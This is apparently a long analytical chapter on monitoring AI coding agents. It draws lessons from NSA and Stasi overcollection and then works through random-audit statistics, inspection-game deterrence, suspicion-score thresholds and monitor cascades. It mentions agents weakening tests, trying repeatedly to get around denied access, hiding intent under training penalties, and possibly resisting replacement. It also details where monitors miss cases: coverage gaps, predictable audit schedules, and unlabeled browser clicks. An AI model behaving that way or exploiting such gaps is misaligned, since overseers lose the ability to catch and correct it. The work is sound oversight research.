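The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects data by machine and gathers far more than any network of informers could. The Intercept's *NSA Officials Privately Criticize “Collect It All” Surveillance* (2015) drew on about a dozen internal documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Many came from columns that analysts wrote for the agency's internal website. One of them, from 2011, warned of "analysis paralysis" and argued that the agency should not enlarge the haystack needlessly while searching for needles. Two others cited the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

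In a 2012 column, an analyst told a story about two traders who buy melons for a dollar each, sell them for a dollar each, and wonder whether they need a bigger truck. The analyst had been trying to work out which sources of telephone records mattered most, in case the agency had to switch some off when storage filled up. The agency had no measure of what each source contributed, and staff joked that the only way to find out was to turn one off and see if anyone screamed. By the end of the day, the analyst was tempted to give up and ask for far more storage instead.

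A slide from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, illustrated the problem with numbers. An analyst who receives three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up. An analyst who receives 300 leads, ten of them interesting, probably can't make much use of them. If each analyst can investigate three leads, the first finds one interesting lead, while the second, picking at random, finds an average of 3 × 10/300, or 0.1. The second analyst therefore finds a tenth as many interesting leads despite receiving ten times as many. A good ranking method would change that result, but without one the extra collection does harm.

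The NSA's leaders disagreed. Keith Alexander, its director until 2014, argued that "you need the haystack to find the needle". He had a point, because analysts can't find a message the agency never collected. Snowden replied that the men behind recent attacks in France, Canada and Australia had already been under surveillance. Their attacks show that collection wasn't enough to stop them, but not that collecting less would have helped.

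The documents are also weaker evidence than their titles suggest. They record the opinions of mid-level staff, some of whom acknowledged the overload but said the agency was coping well. Nobody measured how many threats analysts missed because of the volume. The budget is firmer evidence that the agency took the problem seriously. In 2013 the US intelligence agencies asked Congress for $48.6 million to fund projects to cope with information overload.

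The NSA did end at least one programme partly because of its results. It scrapped its bulk collection of internet metadata, such as the "to" and "from" lines of emails, after a 2011 review found that the programme wasn't fulfilling its mission. Benton Institute's *Surveillance Court Judge Criticized NSA 'Overcollection' of Data* points to another possible reason: the agency had struggled to collect the metadata without taking in private information it had no permission to gather.

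### Did too much information blind the Stasi in 1989?

In the autumn of 1989 hundreds of thousands of East Germans took to the streets, and by January 1990 the government had to dissolve the Stasi. Jedlitschka, who works at the archive that holds the Stasi's files, blames the party's elderly leaders, who did not react to the Stasi's reports in time and gave it no clear goals, so that its officers lost direction as well. He rejects the theory that the Stasi failed because it had collected more than it could make sense of. In his view its system for storing, managing and distributing information worked extremely well until the end.

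The regime's earlier record supports him. In June 1953 more than a million people joined strikes and protests across the country, and nothing on that scale happened again for 36 years. Strikes and other collective protests by workers almost disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Spiekermann says the Stasi was good at infiltrating the opposition. Soutschek rejects the idea that it was a "toothless paper tiger", because officers regularly used the files to persecute dissidents.

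The Stasi was not the only reason for this stability. Between 350,000 and 500,000 Soviet troops were stationed in the country, and Soviet forces had helped put down the 1953 uprising. The Berlin Wall kept people from leaving, and the government also weakened the opposition by selling political prisoners to West Germany. When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev turned to reform in the late 1980s, the regime lost much of its outside support. The Stasi was larger by then than it had been in the 1970s, but its size did not make up for the loss.

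Historians who think the volume of information mattered don't all claim that the Stasi couldn't process it. Jarausch argues that its endless reports created a credibility gap, because party leaders refused to believe that the population was growing restive. Gieseke calls the Stasi's expansion "ballast". He thinks the Stasi was good at protecting the regime from physical threats but useless or harmful to the economy, where its officers interfered with engineers who had contacts in the West. As it tried to monitor more of life, it also became less vigorous in pursuing some of the nonconformity it found.

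Jarausch and Spiekermann describe another weakness that had little to do with volume. The Stasi regarded critics who wanted a more democratic socialism as agents of foreign subversion. An officer with every relevant document could still have misunderstood these critics, because the ministry had decided in advance what an opponent was.

The political explanation of 1989 seems stronger. If overload had been the main cause, the leaders should have lacked warnings, but they had them and did not act. Jedlitschka's argument, however, shows only that the Stasi could find and deliver what it had, not that the last 20 kilometres of files made anyone better informed. The figures from Perleberg suggest that a larger network mostly produced more of the same information. Overcollection probably did not bring the Stasi down, but it took a great deal of labour, and there is little sign that the regime benefited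 much.

### What to collect from AI agents

Collecting takes much less work for an AI developer than it did in Perleberg. Every report there required an informer to write it and an officer to obtain it, so collecting took time from the same people who had to evaluate the results. Agents produce their logs as they work. If each of the 10 million monthly trajectories in the earlier example takes up 200 kilobytes of text, a month's logs come to 2 terabytes. Storing them costs about $40 a month at about two cents per gigabyte, a typical price for cloud storage. Reading them all would still take about 12,500 full-time reviewers.

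Recording everything is therefore the right default for trajectories, because data that was never logged can't be recovered. Developers can search the logs later, when they know what to look for, as OpenAI did after the incidents described in a later section. The lesson of the NSA's melon traders applies instead to anything that takes up a person's attention, such as a new monitor that sends its own alerts.

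If such a monitor flags 0.01% of trajectories, it adds 1,000 alerts a month. At 12 minutes each, they take 200 hours to review, which is the work of two reviewers reading for 100 hours each. If the developer hires nobody, reviewers have to drop 1,000 other alerts. In the earlier example 7.4% of alerts were real, so about 74 of the dropped alerts would have been real. Unless the new monitor finds at least 74 real cases that the old one missed, or finds more serious ones, adding it makes the programme worse.

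Before adding a stream of information, a developer should be able to name its owner, its index and its reader. The owner is a person who is responsible for the stream being complete and decides when to change it or switch it off. The index is the set of details an investigator can use to find the relevant records. The reader may be a monitor or a person, but a person needs hours set aside to read the stream. For the developer in the example, the arrangement might look like this.

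| Stream | Owner | Index | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectories, including subagents | The team that runs the agents | Agent, parent agent, person who started it, model version, time, files and servers touched | A monitor reads all of them; people read selected cases |
| Monitor alerts | The head of the review team | Suspected misbehaviour, severity, monitor version | Reviewers, up to their measured capacity |
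| Reports from employees and users | One named person on the review team | The trajectory and agent concerned | A reviewer, who checks each report against the log |
| Standing permissions that users grant to agents | The security team | User, command, date | A program that looks for overly broad rules; a person who reads its monthly list |

The index needs the most thought at the start, because adding it later is slow. The Stasi's central cards were organised by person, which suited an officer who already had a name. An investigator of AI agents often starts with something else, such as a forbidden server that one agent tried to reach, and will want every other trajectory that touched that server and the logs of any subagents involved. Someone should also write down how the index works, so that after the engineers who built it have left, nobody has to work it out for themselves as the Stasi's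 archivists did.

Developers can then measure what each stream contributes, which the NSA's analyst could not do. For every confirmed case of misbehaviour, the review team records which stream it first found the case in and how many hours it spent reading that stream that month. Perleberg's stocktaking contained part of this information, but the Stasi went on rewarding officers for meetings. A developer can also try the NSA's joke as an experiment, by switching off a stream of alerts for a month but keeping the logs. It can then run the monitor over the logs to see what reviewers would have caught.

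This test is unsuitable for the raw logs, since a record that nobody has opened for a year may later explain an accident. Keeping the logs also creates a security risk, because they can contain passwords, customers' data and unpublished research. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch destroyed most of its files in 1990, but shortly before or after that, the CIA obtained a microfilm copy of its card index with about 300,000 sets of data. How the CIA got the copy remains unclear. A developer that keeps everything should restrict who can search the logs, record each search and set a deletion date that allows for how long problems usually take to come to light.

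## Random sampling: what it can detect, prove and deter

A developer that keeps every log still has to choose which ones its staff will read. The simplest method is the random audit, a close review of cases picked by chance, regardless of their suspicion score. Reviewers may find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to build a monitor for. The results also let the developer estimate how common misbehaviour is among all cases. Nobody can know beforehand which cases the reviewers will open. A review rate of 0.1% is enough for some of these purposes and far too low for others.

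### The chance of seeing a fault at least once

Suppose the developer in the running example picks all of its 10,000 monthly reads at random from its 10 million trajectories. Let *f* now stand for the review rate, which is 0.001. Each trajectory has a 0.999 chance of going unread. If a fault occurs in *k* trajectories, the chance that reviewers read none of them is 0.999 multiplied by itself *k* times, so

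chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

| Trajectories with the fault | Average number in the sample | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95.0% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

Waiting longer doesn't help much with rare faults. A fault that occurs ten times a month appears in the sample once every 100 months on average, or a little over eight years, while one that occurs 5,000 times a month appears about every six days. To have a 95% chance of seeing the ten-case fault within a month, reviewers would have to read 26% of all output, which would take about 3,200 people working full time.

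Reading a random sample of output works well for detecting frequent behavior, such as agents routinely weakening tests to make them pass. It is nearly useless for catching a single serious act, such as one agent copying a password file to an outside server.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find bad cases. In the running example, 7.4% of the monitor's alerts are real, so 1,000 alerts include about 74 bad trajectories, while 1,000 randomly chosen trajectories include 0.1 on average. Judging reviewers by how much misbehaviour they find would therefore lead a manager to abolish random audits. They are worth some of the reviewers' time because they provide evidence about the 9,989,200 trajectories that the monitor let through. A later section uses this evidence to estimate what the monitor missed.

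### What a clean sample proves

Now suppose the reviewers read their 10,000 random trajectories and find nothing wrong. If the true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, the chance that all *n* cases in a sample are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

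because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. For 10,000 clean cases the limit is 0.03%, so there could still be 3,000 bad trajectories among the 10 million.

The developer in the example has 1,000 bad trajectories a month, well within that limit. The chance that its monthly sample of 10,000 contains none of them is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. A manager who took a clean sample as proof of good behaviour would be wrong, because the bad trajectories occur every month whether or not the audit finds one.

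Lowering the limit takes proportionally more reading. Showing that there are fewer than 1,000 bad trajectories a month takes 30,000 clean reads and about 38 reviewers. Showing that there are fewer than ten takes 3 million clean reads and 3,750 reviewers. The developer can also combine reads from several months. Twelve clean months make 120,000 reads, which lowers the limit to 250 bad trajectories a month, but only if the agents behaved the same way throughout. If the developer switched to a new model in July, the reads from January to June are not evidence about the new model's behavior.

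A single finding leaves the rate very uncertain too. One bad case in 10,000 gives a best estimate of 1,000 for the month, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about 50 to 4,700. If the reviewers find one case in March and none in April, the developer has no good reason to think anything improved.

### Sampling by risk group

The developer can get more from the same number of reads by dividing trajectories into risk groups and sampling some groups more heavily. In the invented month below, it uses half of its reads on the 1% of trajectories in which agents have passwords for live systems.

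| Risk group | Trajectories | Read | Chance of selection | Each read case stands for | Bad cases found | Estimated bad cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to live systems | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Can change shared code | 1,900,000 | 3,000 | 0.16% | 633 | 1 | 633 |
| Everything else | 8,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.025% | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |

If a fault occurs ten times and always in the first group, the chance of seeing it rises from 1% to 40%. But the chance of seeing faults elsewhere is much lower. If all ten cases are in the last group, it is now only 0.25%.

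Uneven sampling distorts the raw totals. The reviewers found 11 bad cases in 10,000, which would scale up to 11,000 for the month if every case had been equally likely to be selected. But the reviewers had sampled most heavily where misbehaviour was most common, so the correct method is to weight each finding by one over its chance of selection. A case from the first group then counts for 20 and a case from the second for 633, which gives a weighted total of 833. The unweighted figure is about 13 times as high.

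The zero in the last row is the least certain estimate in the table. Reviewers found nothing bad in 2,000 trajectories, but by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 12,000 bad trajectories in that group. A single finding there would have raised the estimated total by 4,000. A developer that mainly wants to catch dangerous cases can accept this uncertainty, but one that wants to publish an overall rate should read more of the ordinary work.

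Weighting works only if every case has some chance of selection and the developer knows that chance. A reviewer who skips a tedious log and opens the next one breaks the method without leaving any sign in the results. A program should therefore draw the sample and record each case's chance of selection. It should also assign cases to groups using facts settled before the agent starts, such as its permissions, so that neither the agent nor its user can move risky work into a group that reviewers seldom read.

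### Clusters and misjudged cases

These formulas assume that the program picks trajectories one at a time. Reviewers may prefer to read whole jobs, since a subagent's log can be hard to follow without the log of the agent that started it. Suppose each job contains 100 trajectories and the reviewers read 100 of the month's 100,000 jobs, which is still 10,000 trajectories. If the 5,000 faulty trajectories all belong to 50 jobs, the chance of seeing any of them is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, compared with 99.3% when the program picks trajectories one at a time.

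A clean sample of whole jobs also proves less. If the trajectories in each job are either all good or all bad, reading 100 jobs gives only 100 independent observations, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of bad trajectories at 3%. Usually the trajectories in a job are only partly alike. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trajectories in a job and *ρ* measures how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *m* at 100 and *ρ* at 0.1, the 10,000 reads are equivalent to about 917 independent ones, and the limit is 0.33%, about eleven times the 0.03% limit for 10,000 independent reads.

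The remedy is to sample individual trajectories and open the rest of the job only for context. That restores the chance of detection, but it doesn't help when cases are concentrated in a short period. If one faulty instruction caused all 5,000 cases in a single afternoon, a clean sample from the month before would have given no warning.

Reviewers' mistakes weaken the results further. In the visual-search experiments described earlier, people missed 30% of very rare targets. If log reviewers did as badly, their 10,000 reads would detect only as much as 7,000 perfect ones. The upper limit after a clean sample would rise from 3,000 cases to about 4,300, and the chance of catching a fault that occurs 1,000 times would fall from 63% to 50%. That calculation assumes the misses are spread evenly. If reviewers don't understand a certain kind of misbehaviour at all, they will miss every case of it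 however many logs they read.

False accusations raise the estimate. If reviewers wrongly condemn one harmless trajectory in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 with one real case will also produce about ten false findings, making the estimated rate about eleven times too high. Correcting this error takes little work, because a second reviewer can re-read the 11 flagged cases in a little over two hours. Re-reading the other 9,989 to look for misses would almost double the total review work.

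### The inspection game

Audits can also prevent misbehaviour if the party tempted to cheat expects them. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone else is obeying a rule. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir write in *Inspection games* that the field began with the arms-control problems of the 1960s and later spread to auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

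Suppose cheating gains *g* if nobody checks and costs *L* if an audit exposes it, while honesty gains and costs nothing. If the chance of an audit is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average. That is negative, and cheating stops paying, once

*p* > *g* / (*g* + *L*).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives an equivalent condition for a state tempted to break an arms treaty it has signed. The same calculation applies to an engineer who saves an hour by giving an agent wider permissions than the rules allow, but loses nine hours to retraining and paperwork if an audit exposes it. To deter the engineer, the chance of an audit must exceed 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Breaking the rule saves half an hour on average if that chance is 5%, and loses an hour if it is 20%. At the developer's review rate of 0.1%, the penalty would have to exceed 999 hours, about six months of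 work, to deter the same violation.

Avenhaus also applies the model to ticket inspection on public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. With an invented fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1.50 per passenger checked, a passenger breaks even on cheating when the chance of a check is 3/60, or 5%. The transport company breaks even on checking when 1.50/60, or 2.5%, of passengers have no ticket. In the model's equilibrium, both are indifferent, so 5% of passengers are checked and 2.5% cheat.

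Full compliance is not an equilibrium here, because if everyone paid, the inspections would bring in nothing, the company would have a reason to stop them, and cheating would become profitable again. An AI developer could fall into the same cycle. After random audits find nothing for several months, they look like a waste of reviewers' time, especially when there is a backlog of alerts.

One solution is to announce an audit policy and keep to it even when audits find nothing. In a version of the treaty model that allows for false alarms, Avenhaus shows that a credible announcement leads the inspected state to comply, where it would otherwise cheat some of the time. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, extends the idea to a series of inspections. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party complies for as long as inspections remain. A developer that used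 up its monthly audits by the 20th would therefore lose their deterrent effect for the rest of the month, if its staff could tell that none were left. It can avoid this by giving trajectories the same chance of selection every day.

Munich's inspectors were checking at close to the rate the model recommends. Avenhaus attributes their losses partly to predictability, because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. He also thinks the inspectors took too little account of differences in when and how often people travel. Work on arms control suggests that inspectors should focus on the places where cheating is most profitable, and that cheating will be concentrated there too.

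### Why slightly too few audits may deter nobody

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) calculates how often to audit people who apply for benefits, credit or tax relief. The "agents" are these applicants, not AI agents. In the model, the auditor announces the chance of an audit for each kind of claim, and the applicants respond in whatever way suits them best. If several responses suit them equally well, they choose the one that is worst for the auditor.

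In one of the paper's examples, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4. An applicant who lies gains 1 if not audited and loses 3 if audited, ending up with 2 − 4 = −2 instead of 1. The threshold audit rate is therefore 1/(1 + 3), or one in four. Applicants entitled to 1 all claim 2 when the rate is below this threshold and all tell the truth when it is above. If each audit costs 1, the auditor's payoff jumps from 0.25 at the threshold to almost 1.9 just above it.

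In this model, a 24% audit rate deters nobody and a 26% rate deters everyone. The auditor should aim a little above the threshold, because applicants at the threshold are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and might all lie. A small budget spread evenly over every group may leave all of them below the threshold, while concentrating it on one group would at least deter cheating there. In the paper's simulations, the best policies check high claims most often and never check the lowest claims, because nobody gains by faking those.

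Das and colleagues also find that doubling the penalty lets the auditor check half as many claims with the same effect. Dividing applicants into more categories improved results quickly at first but made little difference beyond a moderate number, which suggests that an AI developer doesn't need dozens of risk groups. Both results depend on audits always discovering the truth. The paper leaves the case of auditors who make mistakes to future work, though that case is more realistic for people reading long agent logs.

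Real people also don't all change their behaviour at one threshold, because they gain different amounts from cheating and few know their true chance of an audit. We need experiments to learn how they respond.

### A tax experiment with 40,000 Danes

One of the best studies of audits was a field experiment on Danish taxpayers, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). It used a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said that half of the people in the recipient's group would be audited. Because the authority chose at random whom to audit and who got a letter, differences in what people later reported could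 be attributed to the audits and the threats.

People who had been audited, or had received a letter, reported more of the income that the tax authority could learn about only from them. Neither audits nor letters had any effect on income that employers, banks and other third parties reported directly to the authority. There was almost no evasion to deter on that income, because the first round of audits had found close to zero, compared with a substantial amount on the rest. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest.

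The experiment is good evidence that random audits and credible threats change people's behaviour. It also suggests that an independent record can do more than either. An AI agent's closing message is like self-reported income, while the computer's log of the agent's commands and their results is more like a report from an employer. If an agent says that all the tests passed, a program can check that claim against the logged results in all 10 million trajectories, without waiting for an audit.

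The Danish result depended on people remembering the audit a year later, or reading the letter and worrying about it. Staff who run agents and customers who use them can do both. A developer can therefore expect random audits to deter some misuse and careless supervision, but it is much less clear that audits can deter the agents themselves.

### What would count as a penalty for an AI

The most plausible penalty is a lower score in training. Developers train models partly by scoring their attempts at tasks and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an honest attempt scores 0, undetected cheating scores *g*, and cheating that an audit exposes scores −*L*. If reviewers audit a share *p* of the attempts, cheating scores (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average, as in the inspection game. Training makes cheating more common if *p* is below the threshold where this average equals 0, and less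 common if *p* is above it. Because training changes the model directly, the penalty can work even if the model doesn't fear or remember it.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use the word "incentive" in this sense. They analyse a pair of AI systems, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to challenge the answers, and train both. The auditor earns *c* for catching a bad answer, pays *a* for each audit and loses *w* for a false alarm. In equilibrium the solver behaves well in a share of cases equal to

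(*c* − *a*) / (*c* + *w*).

If *c* is 10, *a* is 1 and *w* is 5, that is 60%. The solver's own penalty doesn't appear in the formula. If it is harsher, fewer audits keep the solver in check, so the auditor audits less and the solver misbehaves as often as before. The result resembles the Munich problem, with a learning system in place of the transport company. Agarwal and colleagues show that the two systems do not reliably settle at this equilibrium, and they propose adjusting the rewards during training.

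The experiment used a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver could write a program or decline to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a fault. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards during training. The share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, or with no auditor in training, it stayed at about 60%. On a separate set of 400 problems, the rate was 57%, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions. Part of the improvement came from declining to answer more often, and the new model solved fewer of those 400 problems than the fixed-reward version did.

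These results show that penalties can change a model's behaviour, but they come from one training run for each method, and the auditor saw every program the solver submitted. They are therefore little evidence of whether auditing one case in a thousand would work. Feeding audit findings back into training also risks teaching models to hide their intent, as happened when OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts".

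### Whether an agent can remember being caught

An operator can also penalize an agent while it is in use, for example by cutting its computing budget, withdrawing its permissions or replacing it. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) designs such a system for personal assistants that keep a memory and an account over many weeks. The agents earn computing credits, gain authority after verified success and lose authority after a verified incident.

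The system includes an audit scheduler, a program that decides how to spend a fixed budget on different kinds of check. If the checks fail independently, a false claim of success escapes only when all of them miss it. A check that catches 50% of false claims and another that catches 40% would together catch 70% (1 − 0.5 × 0.6). The scheduler ranks the checks by how much each reduces the chance of escape relative to its cost, and runs them in that order until the budget is spent. Su argues that predictable audits amount to no audits for an agent that can tell which claims will be checked, because it could cheat on all the others. The scheduler therefore assigns audits at random.

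In Su's simulation of 3,000 tasks, the full system reduced false claims from 33% of all claimed successes to 11.5%. Audits contributed little to this reduction, since removing verification raised the figure only to 13.7%. The simulation also assumes that agents make fewer false claims when checks are stronger, so it can't show that real agents would.

Su ran one experiment with real models, covering 60 tasks and 240 runs. In half of the runs, the instructions told the agent that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. With the model and computing budget fixed, the success rate was 87% with this message and 90% without it, a difference well within chance. The agents made almost no false claims in either condition, so the message had little cheating to deter. No agent was threatened with an audit or actually lost anything, either. The experiment gives reason to doubt that stern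 instructions improve an agent's work, but it did not test deterrence.

In Su's theory, deterrence depends on memory. Suppose an agent gains 1 from each task it does honestly, or 1.5 once from cutting corners, after which the operator stops offering bonuses. Honest work is the better choice only if the agent gives the next task at least a third of the weight it gives the current one. If the operator wipes the agent's memory and record after every task, that weight is zero and the threat of losing bonuses does not deter it. Many agents work under roughly those conditions. They start each task afresh, and exposing one copy in an audit does not affect what other copies do later unless somebody changes the model, its instructions or its permissions.

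An agent could still respond to audits it had never experienced, because its instructions might mention them or it might have read about them in training. A model that reasoned about all its copies together would also face a much higher chance of an audit than any single copy. One trajectory has a 0.1% chance of being audited, but a habit that appears in 5,000 trajectories has a 99.3% chance of being audited at least once. The developer might then retrain the model that all the copies share. No experiment described here tests whether models reason this way.

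Making agents more sensitive to penalties also creates a risk. Su's design deters an agent by making continued operation valuable to it, and Su acknowledges that a sufficiently capable agent could learn to protect that value, for instance by resisting replacement. Human oversight depends on being able to switch an agent off, and nobody has yet shown that the deterrent works, so giving an agent a reason to stay on is not worth the risk. A developer should set its audit rate by what it needs to detect and measure, and assume that the audits will not deter its agents.

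## Choosing what to read first: suspicion scores and false alarms

Random audits show how common misbehaviour is, but they seldom find a rare case in time to do anything about it. To catch such cases in time, developers rely on triage, in which a monitor gives each trajectory a suspicion score and reviewers read from the highest score down until their time runs out. How much misbehaviour they find depends on how many harmless trajectories score as high as the bad ones.

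### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

A kind of misbehaviour ten times rarer than in the running example would occur in 100 of the month's 10 million trajectories. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor would flag 90 of them, along with 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless trajectories. Fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real. At 12 minutes each, reading the alerts would take 125 people working full time, and each of them would find a real case less than once a month on average.

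Better recall would hardly help. Raising it from 90% to 100% adds ten real cases to the pile, while halving the false-positive rate removes 50,000 false alerts. If the developer's staff can examine 1,000 alerts a month and want to keep all 90 real ones, they have room for 910 false ones. Let *f* again stand for the false-positive rate, *b* for the base rate and *r* for recall. With *N* trajectories and room for *K* alerts, the highest rate they can afford is

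*f* = (*K*/*N* − *rb*) / (1 − *b*).

Here that is 0.0001 − 0.000009, or about 0.009%. The monitor would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of about 110 without missing any more real cases.

### How capacity sets the threshold

The easiest way to get fewer alerts is to raise the threshold, the score at which the monitor flags a trajectory. But a higher threshold also misses more bad trajectories, and how many more depends on how much their scores overlap with those of harmless ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate means the centres of the two curves are about 3.6 standard deviations apart. That distance determines the recall at every other false-positive rate.

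| Alerts a month | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision | Review time at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 90% | 0.09% | 20,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 70% | 0.7% | 2,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 45% | 4.5% | 200 hours |
| 100 | 0.0008% | 24% | 24% | 20 hours |

All four rows describe the same monitor. If the staff can read only 1,000 alerts, its recall in practice is 45%, even if it was higher in a test at a lower threshold. A recall figure means little without the number of alerts needed to reach it. The exact percentages are only illustrative, because real scores don't follow bell curves this neatly, especially at the extremes. But wherever the scores overlap, reducing the number of alerts still means missing more cases.

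Growth in volume has the same effect as a cut in staff. Suppose the number of trajectories rises sixteenfold, as OpenAI's spending on agents did, so that 1,600 a month are bad, and the staff still read 1,000 alerts. To keep alerts at that number, the developer has to raise the threshold until recall falls to about 20%. Precision rises from 4.5% to about 32%, because only the most blatant cases still score high enough. A manager who tracked precision would think the monitor had improved, while missed cases had grown from 55 to about 1,280 a month.

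Reviewers should rank alerts by potential harm as well as likelihood. Suppose one alert has a 2% chance of being a leaked password that would take 1,000 hours to put right, and another has a 60% chance of being a weakened test that would take 10 hours. The expected repair time is 20 hours for the password and 6 for the test, so reviewers should read the password alert first even though it is almost certainly false. A team that ranks this way will have lower precision than one that ranks by likelihood alone, and its manager shouldn't treat that as poor performance.

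### OpenAI's monitor in March 2026

The monitor that OpenAI ran on its internal coding agents shows how strict such a threshold can be. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor used the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model and reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. It read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, commands and results. It looked for behaviour that departed from what the user wanted or broke the company's security rules, and gave each suspicious case a category and severity.

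The monitor raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or about seven a day, and many of them were planned tests. Even if all of them had been false, the false-alarm rate would have been at most one in 20,000 trajectories (0.005%), about half the 0.009% in the worked example. At 12 minutes each, one person could read seven alerts in less than an hour and a half. Investigations by OpenAI's safety and security teams presumably take much longer, but reading time alone is unlikely to explain why there were so few alerts.

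OpenAI's agents may have done little that was seriously wrong, or OpenAI may have set a high threshold for moderate severity. The published figures aren't enough to tell which, because the company said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic.

OpenAI also said that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local setups. For 20 million trajectories, 0.1% is 20,000, which is 20 times the number of moderate alerts. An agent in an unusual setup may also be doing unusual work, so the gap could matter more than its size suggests.

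A single real alert can justify a great deal of reading. In one case, the monitor flagged an agent that had been denied access and repeatedly tried to get around the restriction before giving up and finding a permitted approach. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to encouragement in its own standing instructions. After the company rewrote them, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

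### Cheap checks before costly ones

A developer can also cut false alarms by running a cheap check on everything and a costlier one only on what the cheap check flags. Engineers call this a cascade. If the cheap check has recall *r*₁ and false-positive rate *f*₁, and the costly check has *r*₂ and *f*₂ on the cases it receives, then for the whole cascade

recall = *r*₁*r*₂ and false-positive rate = *f*₁*f*₂.

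Suppose each check catches 90% of the bad cases it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The first check reduces 10 million trajectories to about 100,000, including 90 bad ones. The second check then flags 81 of those 90, along with about 1,000 harmless cases, which is close to what the staff can read. The cascade keeps 81% of the original bad cases, compared with 45% for a single check with a higher threshold. If the second check needs 100 times as much computing per case as the first, the cascade uses about 2% of the computing needed to run the second check on everything.

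However, recall falls with every stage. OpenAI places four automated layers before any human response. If they ran strictly in sequence and each caught 90% of the bad cases it received, together they would catch only 66%.

The second check is likely to raise more false alarms than the example assumes, because the first check has already flagged the harmless cases that reach it as suspicious. An agent that handles passwords as a legitimate part of its job may trigger both checks for the same reason. If the second check wrongly flags 10% of the harmless cases it receives instead of 1%, people receive 10,000 false alerts instead of 1,000. Checks that use different evidence, such as the agent's commands and its reasoning, are less likely to make the same mistakes.

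Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a cascade that checks actions before an agent carries them out. A "gate" of simple rules looks for risky single actions and for risky sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule fires, an AI auditor reads the agent's recent steps and judges the action benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones.

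The researchers had an AI model revise the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds. In each round, the model saw examples of harmful runs the current version had missed and safe runs it had wrongly flagged. The researchers accepted a revision only if it raised a score equal to recall minus the false-positive rate and a small penalty for cost. They then tested the result on 149 recorded runs of older AI agents doing simulated office work, from the public benchmark OpenAgentSafety.

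| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned cascade used 69% fewer tokens than auditing every action and raised half as many false alarms, but it caught 59 of the 81 unsafe runs instead of 66. Auditing every action caught ten that the cascade missed. In five of those ten, the gate didn't send the auditor the action that showed the run was unsafe. In the other five, the auditor examined the right actions but judged them too mildly or flagged too few of them as suspicious. Two of the gate's misses were clicks in a web browser, where the log recorded the button's number but not its label, so no rule could have identified what the agent had clicked.

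On this test set, 59 of the cascade's 63 alerts were real, a precision of 94%. Precision was this high because 81 of the 149 trajectories were unsafe, and precision, unlike recall and the false-positive rate, depends on the base rate. With 100 unsafe trajectories in 10 million, the same error rates would produce about 73 real alerts and 588,000 false ones, so about one alert in 8,000 would be real. A balanced test set is still a sensible way to measure recall, since 149 trajectories from ordinary use would probably contain no misbehaviour.

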